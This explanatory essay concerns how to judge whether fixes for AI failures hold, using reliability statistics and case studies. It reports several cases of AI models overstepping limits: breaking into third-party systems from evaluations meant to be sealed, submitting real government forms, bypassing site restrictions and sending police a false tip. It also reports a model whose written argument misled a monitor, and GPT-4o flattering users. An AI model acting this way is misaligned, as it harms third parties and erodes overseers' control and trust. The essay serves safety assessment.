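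The scan may have found one operational fault rather than three, because all three incidents followed from one misunderstanding with one partner. The incidents also involved three different models, so the rate of one per 47,000 runs is an average over models that may have had very different rates.

Zhao warns that 2,000 responses from a language model can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials, because responses may share a user, a conversation or a set of retrieved documents. Salako and Zhao (2022) studied the protection system of a nuclear power plant in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptably high failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. A developer can at least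 record which runs share a scenario, a user or a model version, so that outsiders can count groups of related runs as well as individual runs.

Unequal exposure also distorts the count. Many of the scanned runs may have had no usable connection or given the model no reason to look for one. If only 1,000 runs had both a connection and a reason to look for it, the old failure rate among them was three in 1,000, and ruling out that rate would take about 1,000 more such runs. Another 141,000 runs in sealed environments would add no evidence, because the failure could not have happened in them.

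If the fix is to seal every environment, the dangerous kind of run should no longer occur, so the useful count is how many environments someone has checked and found sealed. Testing whether the models themselves have improved requires deliberately giving them an apparent way out. Anthropic did this in its recreated exercise, where 150 runs were enough to show a large difference between models.

### Starting from an estimate

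Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian inference takes into account whatever else is known about a fix. It starts with an estimate based on that knowledge and updates it as evidence arrives.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a fix works completely and a 30% chance that it does nothing. Let *λ* be the number of failures that the old rate would have produced, on average, during a clean stretch. A perfect fix always gives a clean stretch. A useless one gives a clean stretch with probability e^(−*λ*), if failures arrive at random. The chance that the fix does nothing, given that the stretch was clean, is therefore

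0.3 e^(−*λ*) / (0.3 e^(−*λ*) + 0.7).

When *λ* is 1, 2 or 3, the answer is about 14%, 5% or 2%, respectively. The starting estimate makes a large difference, especially early on.

| Starting chance that the fix does nothing | After 1 expected failure | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| 80% | 60% | 35% | 17% |

The last row might describe a reminder to staff after a failure that nobody has explained. Such a fix needs a much longer clean record to become credible than a well-tested barrier does. The measured failure rates of earlier fixes are the natural source for the starting estimate. Poor detection again weakens the update. If a monitor detects only half the failures, a stretch with *λ* = 2 counts as *λ* = 1, and a starting estimate of 30% falls to 14% instead of 5%.

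The example leaves out the most likely outcome, a partial fix. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the fix works completely, a 30% chance that it removes 70% of failures and a 30% chance that it does nothing. After a failure-free stretch with *λ* = 3, the chance that it does nothing falls to about 3%, but the chance that it works partly falls only to 23%. The chance of at least one failure in the next stretch of the same length is still about 16%, compared with 2% in the simpler example. Ruling out a partial fix therefore takes much more failure-free use than ruling out a useless one.

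Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to avoiding the argument about starting estimates by choosing a neutral one, because different supposedly neutral estimates give conflicting advice when an event has never happened. After 100 clean uses, for instance, two common choices give expected failure rates of about 1% and 0.5%. Winkler et al. also warn that using the 95% upper limit to be cautious can backfire once the figure enters a later decision, and conclude that it is better to be "candid than conservative". A hospital that treated this limit, about 3/*n*, as the actual risk would assign a 10% complication rate to any new operation with 30 clean cases, and might keep using an older one with a known rate of 5%.

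### Failures too rare to count

Failure-free use can't show that a failure is as rare as some systems require. Regulators expect a critical system on a passenger aircraft to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

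They considered an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for a time *t*₀ without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so 30 days without a failure give only even odds of another 30. To reach even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion failure-free hours. Earlier knowledge can shorten the wait, but only if it is very strong. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially believe, before the test begins, that the system will run for a million hours without failing.

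*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testing would take to observe very rare failures. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years of running a single copy, or 114 years of running 10,000 copies at once.

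Developers sometimes hope to avoid long failure-free testing by extrapolating from the bugs they have already fixed, since failures become rarer with each fix. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs and found that the last bug they would need to fix to reach the required failure rate would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later repair takes more testing and improves reliability less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testers needed almost 12 times as much running time to make the average gap between failures 3.6 times longer. The extrapolation also assumes that every repair succeeds. A bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except a long failure-free run after the latest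 repair.

American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). The figure drops to 69 million for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but that assessor must start with a much stronger belief than the claim being tested.

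Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system has to act only once a day and a test of one action takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the one-in-a-billion level in about 16 months. Popular AI services have a similar advantage because they accumulate use quickly. If a service handles ten million sessions a day, its developer could in principle rule out a failure rate above one in 100 million after 30 days without a failure. But customers bear the risk during those 30 days, and somebody has to notice any failure among 300 million sessions. For AI services, the difficulty of detecting failures is likely to limit testing more than the amount of use does. If staff review one session in a thousand and have no other way of learning about failures, the developer would need 82 years instead of 30 days.

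### Conservative Bayesian methods

A full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend such detailed beliefs. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as a 70% chance that the fix is perfect. The method then finds the worst conclusion compatible with that statement and the failure-free record.

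Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked this out for software that may be free of dangerous faults. Let *P* be the starting chance that it is, and let *x* be the chance that a faulty version would have passed the clean stretch by luck. The chance that the next stretch of equal length is also clean is

(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*²) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*).

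If the remaining fault causes frequent failures, it would probably have caused one already. If it causes them very rarely, it probably won't cause one in the next stretch either. The worst case is a fault between these extremes. With *P* at 0.7, the worst-case fault has about a 46% chance of having stayed hidden, and the next stretch then has a 91% chance of being failure-free. The guaranteed chance is above 80% if the starting chance is 50%, and above 95% if it is 90%. These guarantees hold whatever the remaining faults are like, including partial fixes, but they still assume that uses are independent.

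This is much better than the even odds that an observer with no prior knowledge would give, and the improvement comes entirely from accepting some chance that the system is perfect. That assumption is hard to justify for a retrained model, which will probably always have some failure rate. The method can instead start from confidence that the rate is below some very small figure, but the guarantee then weakens as the forecast gets longer.

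The forecast also has to be limited in length because the guaranteed figure falls back towards the starting estimate as the forecast extends further beyond the clean record. Bishop and colleagues use the method to calculate that, with a starting estimate of a 92% chance of perfection, a year without accidents supports 95% confidence for another five years if the amount of driving per year stays the same. If the fleet instead grows steadily from nothing, later years contain much more driving, and the same record supports that confidence for only about 17 months. A developer with a growing product should therefore state its forecast in sessions as well as in months.

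An assumption that looks cautious can also lead to overconfidence. Assuming that an imperfect fix would fail every time looks very pessimistic, but it means that a single clean use "proves" the fix is perfect. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) stresses that a starting assumption is conservative only for a particular claim and a particular set of observations, so an assessor cannot reuse it for a different claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that records which count failures without distinguishing their types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A log for an AI agent's monitor should at least separate harmful actions that the monitor missed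 from harmless ones that it blocked.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback prefer candid estimates, which is sound advice for a developer choosing between two fixes, because exaggerating a risk can lead to the worse choice. The worst case is more useful to someone deciding whether to accept a public assurance, because the party giving the assurance has a stake in the starting estimate.

### When the count restarts

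A record of failure-free use describes one system in one kind of use. Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021).

AI services change so often that few would meet that standard for long. Zhao lists model weights, system prompts, retrieved documents, filters and request routing as parts of the system whose reliability is being judged. Changes in who uses the service, or in how the developer recognises failures, affect the record in other ways.

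| Change | Why the old record may not apply | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | It may choose the harmful action more often | The record of a barrier that also holds against the new model |
| New tools or permissions | They may open new routes to the harm | The record for sessions that cannot use them |
| New users | They may bring about the dangerous situation more often | The record for groups whose use has stayed the same |
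| Changed environment | A connection or safeguard may differ | The record for parts that someone has confirmed are unchanged |
| New monitor or definition of failure | The old count may have missed failures | Old transcripts, once the new monitor has searched them |

It is easy to underestimate how much new users can change a product's failure rate, because the product stays the same. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If customers asked nine questions like those in the easier set for every one like those in the harder set, it would fail about 13% of the time. If the proportions were reversed, it would fail about 41% of the time. Similarly, a coding agent with a clean record among professional engineers could begin to lose data once beginners start using it, even if nobody has changed its code.

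The count of failure-free months must also restart after a new failure, even if the developer repairs the system again, because the earlier months belong to a version that turned out to be faulty.

### Carrying evidence over

Salako, Strigini and Zhao consider the standard's rule too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old version's record is still some evidence of how reliable the new one is. If the new version differs only in having some known defects removed, there is good reason to think it is no worse than the old one, although a repair may have introduced a new fault. They propose expressing the confidence that the new version is no worse as a number and including it in the calculation.

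*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than one driving scenario in 10,000. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot settle the remaining doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

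The exchange rate of roughly eight to one applies to that example, not to AI models, but the simpler calculation from earlier gives a similar discount. Suppose a clean record has reduced the chance that a fix does nothing from 30% to 2%, and the developer then releases a new model to which a working fix has an 80% chance of carrying over. The chance that the fix does nothing in the new model starts at about 22%. Getting back to 2% takes a failure-free period long enough that 2.6 failures would have been expected at the old rate, only slightly fewer than the original three. After a minor update with a 95% chance of carrying over, a period long enough for 1.3 expected failures is sufficient. An old record can therefore reduce the failure-free use needed by more than half after a small change, but by very little after a large one.

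Developers need separate evidence to assume that a new version of an AI model is no worse than the old one. In Anthropic's recreated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 acted harmfully almost four times as often as the older Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone who had applied a clean record from Opus 4.7 to Mythos 5, assuming that newer models behave better, would have been badly wrong. Running both versions through the same held-out tests before release would have revealed the difference in a few hundred runs, far fewer than it takes to build a clean record from scratch.

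## Deciding whether a later event is a recurrence

People often disagree about whether a later event is a recurrence of a fixed failure. The developer may call it a new failure while critics call it the old one, and both may be describing the event accurately. Answering five questions settles many of these disputes and shows what information is missing in the rest.

1. When did the event happen?
2. Was the fix in force at that time and place?
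3. Was the harm of the kind that the claim covered?
4. Was the mechanism the same?
5. Has detection or exposure changed since the fix?

Evaluators should date a later event by when it happened, which may be months before anyone found or disclosed it. To establish whether the fix was in force, they need evidence of whether it was working where the event happened, since an announcement or a maintenance record can be wrong. They should compare the harm and the mechanism with the claim as it stood before the event. A change in detection or exposure rarely alters the verdict on one event, but it matters when counting several.

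| Answers | Verdict | What the event counts against | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happened before the fix | Older event newly found | The search, and any statement of how many failures there had been | Anthropic's intrusion of January 2026, described below |
| It happened later, but the fix was missing there | Fix not applied | The rollout, and any claim that it was complete | The DC-10 that crashed near Paris without its support plate |
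| The fix was in force, and harm and mechanism were the same | Recurrence | The fix | Probably the Comet crash near Naples |
| The fix was in force, but only the harm or only the mechanism was the same | Class drawn too narrowly | The scope of the claim | Foam from a different ramp on Discovery's tank |
| Neither harm nor mechanism was the same | Unrelated | Nothing in the claim | A billing error at Replit |

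Deciding that a class of failures was too narrow takes the most judgement. A developer that stated its limits plainly has said nothing false when a failure happens outside them. But calling the class too narrow is fair if customers could reasonably have read the claim as covering the event, or if the developer's own diagnosis names a cause that both events share. If nobody has published the date or established whether the fix was running, the verdict should be "undetermined", which favours neither side.

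### The incident that the first scan missed

Anthropic never promised that intrusions would stop, but a reader can infer a narrow claim from its July and August measures, that no Claude model will again break into a real system from a supposedly sealed cyber evaluation. Its later disclosures have to be judged against that claim. The fix began with the pause in cyber evaluations on 23 July and continued with stronger isolation.

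The July scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. To disclose quickly, the company relied on an AI agent to decide where to search, and the search missed a set of transcripts in which a model also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR. In one, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

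This event was newly found but happened six months before the fix, so it is no evidence about whether the fix works. It otherwise fits the class well, because the same partner had built the environment and the prompt wrongly described it as having no internet access. It is evidence against the thoroughness of the search and the accuracy of Anthropic's July account, which dated the earliest incidents to April. It may also make the fix easier to test, because if failures were more frequent before the fix, a shorter period without them is enough to show an improvement.

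The mistake was in choosing which transcripts to read, which is easy to overlook when a company reports an exact count of 141,006 runs reviewed. Anthropic's next scan addressed this by covering roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

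That is good evidence that Anthropic's records do not contain many more intrusions of this severity, but weaker evidence that they contain no others. A scan that detects only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), and the staff who designed this one already knew what those four looked like. The remaining 472 million transcripts also went through only the first stage. If reviewers read 10,000 of them at random and found no internet access, then by the rule of three, about 140,000 of the rest could still include it, as many transcripts as the whole July scan covered. A random sample would expose a badly faulty filter, but it could not show that the filter had missed nothing important.

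### The disclosures of 9 October

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions on real websites that the company considers significantly less severe than the earlier intrusions. Anthropic found most of them in the same review. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic had extended the review to tests in which models were deliberately given internet access. It first looked for incidents as severe as the earlier ones, found none, and then searched for milder cases.

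Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice government form. When the practice version failed to open or closed by accident, the model submitted the real form on the government's website, several times in the same evaluation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Claude Mythos 5 got round a restriction on a local government's property map while trying to identify where a photograph was taken. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after a scientific tool there returned an error.

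According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Haiku sent the police tip on 18 July and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police heard about it only in the week of the October report and called the delay "unacceptable". The Tribune and Mint describe the other cases without dating them. A White House statement in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes them as past incidents that Anthropic discovered in late September, so they happened no later than that.

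| Event | When it happened | Was the fix in force? | Same harm and mechanism as the narrow claim? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | No | Yes | Older event newly found |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | No; the pause came five days later and covered only cyber evaluations | No | Older event newly found, and outside the class |
| Commands on a university server | By late September 2026 | Unclear | Similar harm, different mechanism | Older event or class drawn too narrowly, depending on the date |
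| Real forms and restricted data on government sites | By late September 2026 | Unclear | Different harm; partly similar behaviour | Older event or class drawn too narrowly, depending on the date |

None of the October cases is a recurrence under the narrow claim, whatever the missing dates turn out to be, because none began in a cyber evaluation that was supposed to be sealed. Anthropic can fairly say that they do not show its isolation failing.

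They do show how little that isolation covers. A model that submits a real government form because the practice one would not open shows the same recklessness that Anthropic had diagnosed in September. Sealing the test environment does not address this behaviour in tests that need the web. The classifier that Anthropic announced in August does not address it either, because filling in a form on a permitted site is neither an escape attempt nor unexpected internet access. The police tip supports the same conclusion despite its date, because the pause on cyber evaluations would not have prevented an identical tip a week later.

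### Blocking the cases already known

Anthropic tested its new detection and blocking tools on the cases it had reported, and The Tribune relays that the tools blocked every one. This test only replays known failures, and a tool that blocked every form and download would also pass it. The result therefore means little without a count of the harmless actions the tools also block.

The number of cases also matters, and Rijo points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. If there were ten cases, tools that catch only 74% of such actions would have a 5% chance of blocking all ten. This calculation also assumes that the ten are a fair sample of what models will do next, which is doubtful if the engineers could see those cases while building the tools.

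The replay Anthropic reported in September was more informative because some of the tools failed it, which shows a developer what to repair. The live blocking monitors caught the intrusions reliably. The classifiers that guard Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when it works autonomously would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A new monitor that reads a model's chain of thought after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, because the model's written argument that everything was simulated also misled the monitor.

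Anthropic evidently does not consider the October replay sufficient, since it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the tools work reliably. It could get better evidence with little extra work, because the review of transcripts is continuing and the company plans to report further cases. Each new case can be a held-out test of the October tools if nobody adjusts them before running them on it. The October cases could test the classifier announced in August in the same way, and the share it blocked would be worth publishing even if it were embarrassingly low.

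### Distancing through differencing

Richard Cook and David Woods, researchers on safety in complex systems, used the phrase "distancing through differencing" for the habit of dismissing an accident by listing how it differs from one's own situation. The differences may be real, but it is a mistake to conclude from them that there is nothing to learn. They studied a chemical fire at a manufacturing plant whose parent company had already had a similar fire at a plant abroad. Even after this second fire, workers in the same area on a different shift blamed it on the lower skills of the shift on duty.

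Anthropic's July post is a good test of the idea, because it compared the company's three incidents with OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and called them "otherwise quite different". The most important of Anthropic's four reasons was that OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Claude had used a connection that was already open. That difference is real and affects the repair, since an open connection calls for better configuration checks and an unknown flaw calls for isolation that holds even when such a flaw is exploited. But it is not very reassuring. Claude's use of an open connection gives no evidence about whether it would have broken out if the connection had been closed, and Mythos 5 often misbehaved in Anthropic's later test of sandbox escapes.

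Anthropic also pointed out that it had found its incidents through its own review, before the affected organisations noticed anything. This was to its credit, but it is irrelevant to why the models attacked real systems. The remaining two differences did not hold up. Anthropic largely abandoned its view that the failure was operational, and replays suggested that its newest model had stopped by luck. In September, Anthropic drew a sounder distinction by pointing out that each Claude model had worked alone, while OpenAI's agents had shared what they found and so were harder to contain.

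The July list left out what the incidents had in common. Both companies had run their models with fewer restraints than customers get, and nobody intervened in time. Many of the models were also stuck. OpenAI's agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved, and in three of Anthropic's four incidents the model could not easily reach its target or could not abort the task. October's cases include a practice form that would not open and a scientific tool that returned an error. An engineer comparing the two companies' incidents would want to test whether being stuck was the cause, though it may not be, since models often get stuck without attacking anyone. A list of differences gives the engineer no reason to run that test.

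Anthropic's conduct was better than its wording. It responded to OpenAI's disclosure by searching its own records for the same kind of failure, the opposite of what Cook and Woods warned about, and later built tests partly modelled on the OpenAI incident. If it had listed the differences before searching, it might not have searched. One way to test a proposed difference is to ask whether the failure could still have happened without it, and whether the difference changes what needs repair.

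### Widening the class after the event

Critics can make the opposite mistake by broadening the failure class after they learn of the new event. Because of its date, the false police tip cannot show that Anthropic's first fixes failed, even though it became public more than two months after Anthropic announced them. A class such as "an AI model does something unwanted on a real website" would include both the tip and the July intrusions, but it is so broad that no fix could have covered it, and almost any later incident would count as a recurrence.

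The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the intrusions as part of a broad class of failure, weak control over tests across the industry. That class is useful to a regulator deciding what to inspect, but it is a poor basis for judging Anthropic's fix, because Anthropic cannot repair other companies' evaluations. Mint cites an expert who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. This is plausible, since Anthropic found its own incidents only after it started looking. But a suspected incident has no known date or mechanism, so it cannot count against any particular fix.

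Anyone who widens the class of incidents that count as recurrences also has to use the wider class when counting incidents before the fix. Suppose a developer finds 3 break-ins and 20 milder acts before a fix, and no break-ins and 5 milder acts afterwards, with equal exposure and equally good detection. Break-ins fell from 3 to 0, and all incidents fell from 23 to 5. A critic who compares the 3 earlier break-ins with the 5 later milder acts will report an increase, although both kinds of incident became rarer. A developer can exaggerate the improvement by comparing all 23 earlier incidents with the 0 later break-ins.

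A critic may still have good reasons to say that the developer should have made a wider claim, but this is different from saying that the fix failed. The fair way to argue for a wider claim is to name the extra events it should have covered and hold the developer to the wider class from then on.

### When a harder search looks like more failures

Anthropic announced three incidents in July, a fourth in September and several further types of unintended action in October. The January intrusion and the police tip both came before the pause on 23 July, and the search had grown, so the series of announcements does not show that the company was steadily losing control of its models. Customers and regulators who judge developers by the number of incidents they disclose give them a reason not to search, because a developer that never searched would have had nothing to announce.

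One correction is to divide each count by the share of failures that the search could detect. If a developer found 3 incidents in a year when it detected a quarter of them, there were probably about 12. If it found 6 the next year, when it detected three quarters, there were probably about 8, a third fewer even though the published count doubled.

Such shares are hard to estimate, and with counts this small the result is rough. It is often easier to run the new search on the old records, as Anthropic did with its wide scan, and compare the two periods using only that search and one severity threshold. This works only if the developer has kept the old transcripts and publishes when each event happened. That date matters more for judging a fix than the date the developer found the event.

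Exposure, meaning the opportunity for the failure to recur, needs the same treatment. With live internet access switched off, an autumn without a recurrence in Anthropic's internal evaluations would be evidence that the restriction works, but not that the models have improved.

A developer may report more old events because it searched harder, but that does not account for an event that happened while the fix was in force, or excuse a long delay in telling those affected. The January intrusion was discovered about seven months after it happened, and the police tip after about ten weeks. The delay should be far shorter for anything that happens once the new monitors are running, and Anthropic could publish that delay without naming the organisations involved.

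Reports from outsiders are another check on the search. Rijo mentions that the operator of da.gd, a link-shortening service, contacted Anthropic, whose models had used such services to get around limits on their web tool. If the operator wrote before Anthropic's own review found the activity, the company's monitoring had missed it, even if the activity did no harm and fell outside every claim the company had made.

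## What happened after AI developers gave assurances

Anthropic has published far more about its intrusions than most developers publish about a failure. Outsiders usually have to judge an assurance from a short statement, a list of measures and whatever users or journalists notice afterwards. Five other cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare what the developer said, which cause it named, what it changed and what happened next.

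### Grok's prompt and Grok's pictures

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers people publicly on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. In May, Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that on 14 May somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt.

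The harm differed from February's, but xAI said both incidents happened because someone had changed the prompt without approval. In February, xAI had restored the prompt but announced no new check, so there was no new safeguard for the May change to bypass.

In May, xAI promised to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without a review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* adds that xAI would publish its system prompts on GitHub and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock. xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its existing review process. The value of the new check therefore depended on whether it would block unreviewed changes or only forbid them more firmly, and xAI did not say which it would do.

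On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed one of its software updates, which had been live for 16 hours. According to xAI, the update restored old instructions that led Grok to mirror the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

The review xAI promised in May could have worked perfectly without preventing the July failure, because reviewers can approve a bad change. The July failure counts as a recurrence if the failure class is changed instructions that make Grok post racist claims in public, but not if it is unauthorised edits to the prompt. People who read the May assurance presumably cared much more about what Grok would post than about who had approved its instructions, so it is fair to say xAI defined the class too narrowly.

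The other two measures are easier to judge. A team watching around the clock should have cut such an incident short, but this one lasted 16 hours, which suggests that the team either was not yet working or could not act quickly. Publishing the prompts worked somewhat better. Outsiders found a recently added line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI deleted it. But xAI traced the posts to older instructions, so the published prompt showed outsiders only some of the relevant instructions.

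A different failure followed in the winter, when people used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. On 14 January 2026, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction also applied to paying users.

The assurance referred to "the Grok account", but Grok also exists as a separate app and website, and Guardian journalists soon found that this version would still undress people in photographs. Reuters reporters then gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and their colleagues. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in one round (82%) and 29 of 43 in a later one (67%), often after a reporter had told it that the person did not consent. With so few requests, the drop between rounds could easily be due to chance. Reuters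 also reported that the public Grok account was producing far fewer such images than before.

The limit appears to have largely worked in the place X named. It did much less to protect the people in the photographs, since an image from the separate app is just as harmful. The Reuters rates do not show how much the limits reduced the harm overall, because they come from requests that reporters wrote to test the limits, and nobody had given Grok the same requests before January.

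### Flattery in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

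OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives one cause for the model's sycophancy and another for the update's release. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

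The model passed testing because none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Those evaluations had good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the metrics looked good. It said it might also let volunteers try some models early. It did not promise that sycophancy would never return, and it warned that its evaluations would not catch everything.

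Restoring the old version removed the April update completely, but it returned users to a model that was still fairly sycophantic. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that GPT-4o had given sycophantic answers to 14.5% of prompts designed to provoke them, and that GPT-5 did so for less than 6%, a fix effectiveness factor of about 0.6. In early measurements of real use, OpenAI reported that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

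OpenAI made these measurements itself, and they do not show which change helped, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways. They do show that OpenAI had started measuring sycophancy, as promised. Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers GPT-4o back, keeping the old behaviour available for longer than it had planned. The complaints came from the same preference for agreeable answers that had distorted the thumbs-up signal in April.

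OpenAI's promise to block launches is the hardest to check, because outsiders normally learn nothing about a model that testers stopped. A sycophantic release would be evidence that the promise had failed, but the absence of one could mean either that the rule worked or that it was never needed.

### Worse answers from Claude, twice

Users complained throughout August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models, and said Anthropic had resolved them. The complaints returned in spring 2026, and Nolan (2026) reported on them in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April. Nine days later, Anthropic confirmed three more faults, this time in its coding agent, Claude Code, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality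 reports* promised changes to make similar problems "much less likely to happen again".

| What changed | Introduced | First fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| A wrong setting put stray characters into answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A faulty shortcut sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
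| Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| A new instruction told the model to keep its answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Whether Anthropic's first assurance failed depends on whether "degraded quality" is one class of failure. For customers it is, because Claude's answers got worse twice within nine months. But that class is too broad for testing the 2025 fixes, because no server repair could have stopped Anthropic from choosing a lower default effort, which deliberately traded some quality for speed.

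Counting only failures in the serving infrastructure is fairer to the engineers, and by that measure the fixes seem to have held. Anthropic said in April that it had immediately confirmed that its API and the layer that runs the models were unaffected. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, likewise concluded that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models were not to blame. The infrastructure faults have had no known recurrence for about seven months, although the evidence comes from the company that missed them for weeks the first time.

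A third definition of the class covers changes that make answers worse and that Anthropic's own tests miss. All three faults of 2025 fit it, as do two of the three in 2026. The exception is the lower effort setting, where Anthropic's tests had detected a slight loss and the company accepted it. This class matters most for the assurance because better testing was supposed to address it. In 2025 Anthropic conceded that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting, and promised more sensitive ones that would run continuously on live systems. In 2026 it again found that neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem at first.

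These problems escaped detection for new reasons. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it in the versions staff were using. The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic's next measures address both reasons by having more staff use the public version and running a broad set of tests on every change to the prompt.

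Detection does not look much faster either. By the dates in the table, the 2025 faults lasted 16 days on average and the 2026 faults about 18. The comparison is rough, because each group has only three faults and some of the 2025 faults persisted on certain models and platforms after the first repair. Still, there is no sign here that the promised tests were catching faults sooner by April.

The first assurance also came slightly early. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, said that every root cause had been mitigated and that there were no ongoing issues. But the routing fix did not reach everyone on Google's cloud platform until 16 September, or on Amazon's until 18 September. Few requests were still being misrouted by then (fewer than one in 250,000 on Google's platform), so the overstatement did little harm. Still, a customer on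 either platform would have been right to attribute a bad answer that week to a fix that had not yet been applied.

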